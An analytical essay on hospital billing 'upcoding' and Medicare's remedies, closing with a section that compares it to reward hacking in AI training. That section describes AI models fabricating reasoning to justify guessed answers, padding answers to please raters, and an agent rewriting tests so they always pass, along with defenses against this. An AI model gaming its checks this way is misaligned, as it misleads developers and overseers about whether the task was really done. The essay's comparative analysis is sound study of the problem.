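In an estimate published on September 24, 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose 31 member insurers cover more than 100 million people, reported that more complex billing added $942 million to the members' costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Of this, $653 million came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55 percent and recorded excess acid in the body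 by 33 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. Diagnoses of anemia also rose, but blood transfusions did not.

The $942 million comes to less than $5 per member per year. It is an estimate of the cost of all the additional complex coding, not just the part caused by AI. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that the association's Luke Chalker told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools were playing a role.

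The association had set out its approach in more detail in March. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) used members' claims from April 2022 to March 2025 to calculate what inpatient care would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. They attributed the difference to coding. This assumes that patients did not become any sicker, so the argument depends heavily on the comparison of diagnoses with treatment.

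Their main example was anemia after childbirth. They divided hospitals by how fast the diagnosis had grown:

| Hospitals | Maternity stays coded with anemia, 2022 to 2025 | Maternity stays with a transfusion, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30 percent | 4.0% to 12.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% to 8.2% | 1.1% to 1.1% |

A jump of eight points in the diagnosis with almost no change in transfusions suggests that reporting changed. But the fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so roughly half of their increase could have been catching up. Also, transfusion is a treatment for serious anemia, and doctors often treat milder cases with iron. If the hospitals had started recording mild cases, transfusions would stay flat even if every diagnosis was correct.

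One audit gives more direct evidence of false coding. A Blue Cross insurer reviewed a set of cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays coded with anemia had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent. It found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria. However, the insurer chose the system because it was an extreme case, and the insurer's own obstetrician helped with the review.

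The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker. Wennberg and colleagues rely on surveys and press releases showing that hospitals were adopting AI tools in the same years. They do not compare hospitals that adopted the tools with those that did not, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues did for electronic records. Crespin and colleagues also found a large rise in severity coding before these tools were in wide use. Still, software companies market the tools partly as a way to raise revenue, and one advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent.

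Hospitals reject the insurers' account. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the $942 million estimate, argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved to outpatient care, and that AI makes coding more accurate. It cites a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. This reasoning is circular, because hospitals' own codes determine the index, and the dispute is about whether those codes have changed.

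The software makers say their tools correct years of under-documentation, and they blame the billing system for the higher costs (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The insurers partly accept the point about documentation. Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross association allows for "an element of correct coding" but considers technology-assisted upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

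Everyone in this argument has money at stake. Hospitals earn more from complex codes, software companies sell tools that find them, and insurers pay the bills. But in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government pays insurers more for members with more recorded illness. The hospital association cites a 2025 estimate from Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

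The Brown University economist Christopher Whaley thinks that many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate and that hospitals had missed them before. But he told CNBC, in remarks quoted by Bot Mutiny, that some "clinically just don't really matter" to the patient's care and still raise the payment. An auditor would have no reason to reject such a code, because the patient does have the condition, even though it requires no extra treatment.

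## Which remedies fit, and what carries over to AI

Medicare has tried several remedies for DRG creep, some of which work better against false coding and others against fuller coding. This is because false codes make the measure less accurate, while fuller coding can raise payments even when it makes the measure more accurate.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

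- Regressional: the proxy contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error.
- Extremal: the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.
- Adversarial: someone whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks the link.

False coding is adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type a "cobra effect", after a story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The reward gives people a reason to raise the proxy, and they do it by changing something the regulator had overlooked or treated as constant. In Medicare, hospitals changed what they wrote down, for example by inventing a complication for a dehydrated patient.

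Fuller coding has the same incentive but fits the category less well. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. A hospital that starts recording real complications it used to omit can strengthen that relationship, because its codes now separate patients with complications from those without. MedPAC (2010), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, acknowledged that better documentation measures severity more accurately, even though it raises payments without any real change in the patients.

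In that case, the price is wrong because Medicare calculated it from records that left out many complications. This is closer to the extremal variant, since Medicare observed a relationship under one set of conditions and relied on it under another. Medicare can correct a wrong price, unlike a false diagnosis, without accusing anyone.

### Lowering everyone's rates

Medicare's yearly recalculation of the DRG weights normally stops small changes in the categories from raising average payments. It works less well after a major reform, because the latest available claims come from before hospitals had a reason to respond.

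In October 2007, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the successor to the Health Care Financing Administration, replaced 538 DRGs with 745 that distinguished more levels of severity. CMS's *Improving Medicare's Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2007) explains why the agency expected coding to change. Maryland had recently adopted a similar system, which gave CMS's actuaries some evidence on coding, and MedPAC had found that earlier offsets for coding changes were consistently too small. CMS therefore planned to cut all hospitals' rates in advance, by 1.2 percent in fiscal year 2008 and by 1.8 percent in each of the next two years.

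The American Hospital Association's *Medicare Inpatient PPS* (2007) called the cut "arbitrary and unnecessary" and put its cost at more than $20 billion over five years. CMS's page for the rule, *Changes to the Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2007), records that a law enacted on September 29, two days before the fiscal year began, reduced the first cut to 0.6 percent. The same law halved the second cut to 0.9 percent.

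Coding then raised payments by more than CMS had planned to offset:

| Fiscal year | Planned cut, cumulative | Actual cut, cumulative | Effect of coding, cumulative | Overpayment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 2009 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 3.9% |

Overpayments for the two years totaled $6.9 billion. To check CMS's estimate of the coding effect, MedPAC ran the 2009 claims through both the 2007 and the 2009 versions of the DRGs. For the same patients and codes, the case-mix index was 5.6 percent higher under the 2009 version. Claims from before the reform already showed a gap of 0.2 percent, and removing it leaves 5.4 percent (1.056 ÷ 1.002 = 1.054).

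MedPAC overstated its case in calling this increase unreal "by definition". The new categories pay extra for major complications, so the gap would also have widened if more patients had really developed them. MedPAC's better evidence is that all but one of the 259 conditions and procedures that the new system divides by severity showed essentially the same shift toward the highest-paying tier in 2008 and 2009. Patients with nearly every condition are unlikely to have suddenly become sicker in the same two years.

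Recovering the money took until 2017. According to *Medicare's FY 2012 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (CMS, 2011), CMS made temporary cuts to recover the overpayments from 2008 and 2009, but did not start phasing in a permanent 3.9 percent cut until 2012. Meanwhile the overpayments continued, and Congress later ordered CMS to recover another $11 billion. Recovering it in one year would have required a 9.3 percent cut, according to HFMA (2022), an association of health care finance managers. CMS instead cut rates by 0.8 percent a year for three years and then by 1.5 percent, according to its *Estimate of Medicare Documentation and Coding Adjustments* (2016).

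A general cut also lowers payments to hospitals whose coding has barely changed. Suppose two hospitals each receive $100 million a year, and changes in coding raise payments by 8 percent at one and 2 percent at the other. If Medicare cuts all rates by 5 percent to offset the average increase, the first hospital ends up with $102.6 million and the second with $96.9 million. MedPAC defended equal treatment by arguing that all hospitals had the same incentive to improve their coding and the same capacity to benefit. The claim about capacity is doubtful, because Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that hospitals with electronic records responded more strongly to the same reform.

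The cut also barely reduces the incentive to code more. After a 5 percent cut, finding a complication for the dehydrated patient would still bring in about $1,040 instead of nearly $1,100. The trade publication HealthLeaders Media advised hospitals that the cumulative 1.5 percent cut "can be countered" by strong clinical documentation. A hospital content with its old records then had to improve them just to keep its income steady. Rate offsets therefore suit widespread fuller coding, where the aim is to correct the price, but they are a poor remedy for false coding because honest hospitals pay part of the cost.

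### Attestation, outside review and fraud law

The physician's signed attestation made a particular person answerable for a false diagnosis, and the Inspector General's staff thought it had made physicians more cautious by 1988. The attestation costs little, but an honest hospital loses money if a cautious physician leaves out a genuine complication.

Outside reviewers have no financial interest in the codes, so they are well placed to catch a diagnosis that the chart contradicts. They can also correct errors that cost the hospital money. But they rely on a chart that the hospital wrote, and answering their questions takes staff time even at an honest hospital.

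Audits and fraud law make false coding more expensive. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, model the decision for Medicare Advantage insurers, whose payments rise with their members' recorded illness. Each insurer chooses the diagnosis rate *d* that maximizes

*R(d) − λ × c(d − d\*)*

Here *d\** is the true rate, *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of overstating the rate, and *λ* measures how reluctant the insurer is to game the system. A greater risk of punishment would raise *λ*.

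The model also shows how an audit can target the wrong insurer. In one example, the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the overstatement, weighted by *λ*, so each insurer overstates its rate by 1/(2*λ*). An insurer with a true rate of 5 percent and a *λ* of 10 reports 10 percent, while one with a true rate of 12 percent and a *λ* of 30 reports about 14 percent. An auditor who investigates the highest reported rate will pick the second insurer, though it overstates its rate by much less. In simulations where the worst offenders had the healthiest members, choosing whom to audit by reported rates did worse than choosing at random.

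Chang and colleagues estimate that upcoding by these insurers costs over $12 billion a year, compared with $100.7 million spent on audits in 2023, and note that penalties are rare. Still, the fall in use of the highest-paying pneumonia code after the lawsuits of the 1990s suggests that fraud law can have a large effect. It is most useful against invented diagnoses. Courts should not punish a hospital for recording a minor but genuine complication, and fear of prosecution may lead hospitals to drop accurate codes.

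### Redrawing the categories

Medicare can also change which diagnoses raise the payment. For the 2007 reform, CMS reviewed 13,549 secondary diagnosis codes to find conditions that substantially increased the resources a patient needed, for example by requiring intensive monitoring. Adult pneumonia went from two DRGs to three, for patients with a major complication, an ordinary complication or neither.

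According to the AHA, the share of cases that qualified for higher payment fell from 78 to 59 percent. Gowrisankaran and colleagues give 40.3 percent, which is closer to the 41 percent in CMS's original proposal. Hospitals could no longer earn more by recording many of the milder chronic conditions, and hospitals with severely ill patients received payments closer to their costs. The AHA expected large urban and teaching hospitals to gain, and smaller and rural ones to lose because their patients were less severely ill.

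This remedy improves the proxy, which a general rate cut cannot do. But the finer categories also gave hospitals new reasons to document severity, and the 5.4 percent rise followed.

The October 2008 penalty was a narrower change that stopped hospital-acquired complications from raising the payment. For urinary infections from catheters, the payment now depended on when the infection began, and the hospital still supplied the evidence. The final rule in the Federal Register (2007) reports that commenters warned hospitals would do more urine tests on admission to identify infections that patients already had. CMS replied that such tests were appropriate when there was a clinical reason for them.

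### Checking codes against later outcomes

Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, propose a test based on what happens to patients after a diagnosis is coded. Unlike a false code, a real illness affects later outcomes, such as the risk of death. If an insurer gives a diagnosis to members who don't have the illness, members with that code will do better on average than the illness would predict.

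The test compares the insurer's records with trusted data from a setting where nobody gains by exaggerating. It estimates the misreporting rate, which is the share of reported diagnoses that are false:

*misreporting rate = (effect expected for coded patients − effect observed) ÷ effect expected for uncoded patients*

The expected effects are estimates, from the trusted data, of how much the illness would raise the risk of death among people like the insurer's coded members and among people like its uncoded members. The observed effect is the difference in that risk between the insurer's coded members and comparable members without the code. The formula divides by the expected effect for uncoded members because false codes go to people who do not have the illness, and these people may differ in age or general health from those who do.

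Suppose the trusted data show that an illness raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points in both groups, but among the insurer's members, those with the code have a risk only 15 points higher than those without it. The misreporting rate is then (20 − 15) ÷ 20, or 25 percent. For example, if 750 of 1,000 coded members are ill and have an extra risk of 20 points, while the other 250 have no extra risk, the average extra risk is 15 points.

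Zapzalka and colleagues applied the test to Medicare Advantage, using traditional Medicare as the trusted data and death within the year as the outcome. They studied people who had just switched to a private plan, because the plan could not have influenced the earlier diagnoses used to find comparable patients.

Estimated misreporting rates were significantly above zero for two diagnoses that raised payments, one of them malnutrition. As a check, the same test was run on two diagnoses that earned the plans nothing, and those rates were not significantly different from zero. In a comparison of five insurers on one of the paid diagnoses, two had rates significantly above zero. The other three may also have misreported, but too little for the test to detect.

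The check helps rule out some innocent explanations. If private plans gave better care and so made illnesses less deadly, the unpaid diagnoses should have shown weaker effects too. But the check does not rule out explanations that apply only to paid diagnoses. A plan that searches hard for a paid diagnosis will find more mild cases, which are less likely to be fatal, and the formula would count some of these real cases as false.

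It also assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects both whether patients have the illness and whether they die. Frailty could be such a factor if the records describe it poorly. Zapzalka and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can confirm this assumption.

Chang and colleagues looked for upcoding in traditional Medicare by ranking US states on how often comparable patients were diagnosed with diabetes. States with more for-profit providers tended to rank higher. However, the researchers examined 104 state statistics, and only one of the five strongest positive correlations was statistically significant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

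Their study raises a problem for the later test, which several of the same researchers developed. Hospitals have a reason to exaggerate in traditional Medicare because it pays them by DRG, even though private insurers have none. If the trusted data from traditional Medicare also contain false codes, illnesses will look less deadly than they are, and the test will probably understate misreporting by private plans.

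### The comparison with reward hacking

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which scores a system's behavior and makes the system more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not serve that goal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains it as an example of Goodhart's law.

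Other researchers have connected gaming in institutions to AI. Manheim and Garrabrant meant their categories to apply to both public policy and machine learning. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) uses the example of English hospitals, which had targets for emergency department waiting times. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90 percent of patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey reported waits that short. Thomas and Uminsky distinguish such cases from reward hacking, which they describe as an algorithm's internal behavior. Chang and colleagues treat upcoding as the gaming of a payment formula by companies. Comparing DRG coding with reward hacking therefore goes beyond what either paper argues.

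Medicare billing and AI training are most alike in relying on self-reported evidence. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes training in which the evaluator sees only a language model's final answer and its written reasoning. A model that guesses the answer and then makes up a justification can receive the same score as one that works it out. An auditor has a similar difficulty with a chart that a hospital wrote with payment in mind. The survey also reports that human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so models learn to pad them. Length had been a rough sign of thoroughness, much as a long list of secondary diagnoses had been a rough sign of a sick patient.

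Both settings also favor exploiting the rule. Training reinforces a shortcut if it scores well, whether or not anyone intended it, and Wang and colleagues argue that training often favors shortcuts because they are easier than doing the task. Hospital takeovers had a similar effect by replacing managers who had left money uncollected. Training works much faster because it changes the system's behavior directly, without a change of managers.

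The evaluator of a hospital or an AI system needs a check that the hospital or system does not write. Wang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and rewrites the tests so that they always pass. Developers can keep the tests where the agent cannot edit them. They can also apply the idea behind Zapzalka and colleagues' test by checking how the program runs afterward, which a real repair changes and a rewritten test does not.

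A general rate cut protects Medicare's budget, but it has no useful counterpart in training. Reducing every score by the same percentage leaves a model's possible answers in the same order, so the shortcut still scores best.

Law and professional norms do not carry over well either. Fines and prosecution can deter hospitals and their managers, but an AI system has no money or license to lose, so any legal penalty falls on the people and companies responsible for it. Physicians and coders also learn standards of honesty from a profession that predates the payment rule. Developers try to teach models similar standards, but often with scores that have the same weaknesses as other proxy measures.

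Hospitals also had a legitimate reason to report more, because some of the rise in coding corrected gaps in their earlier records, whereas a model that pads its answers or rewrites its tests corrects nothing. A model's score may also rise because it has become better at the task, but that is comparable to hospitals treating sicker patients, not keeping fuller records.

Whether upcoding counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues include behavior that degrades or bypasses the goal. They also cite a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which pursuing the proxy must make the true outcome worse. The upcoding that Dafny studied is a borderline case, because care stayed largely the same while Medicare paid more. If the goal was only good care, upcoding bypassed it without measurable harm and meets only the broader definition. If the goal included paying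 hospitals according to their patients' needs, the overpayment was itself a harm, and upcoding meets both definitions.
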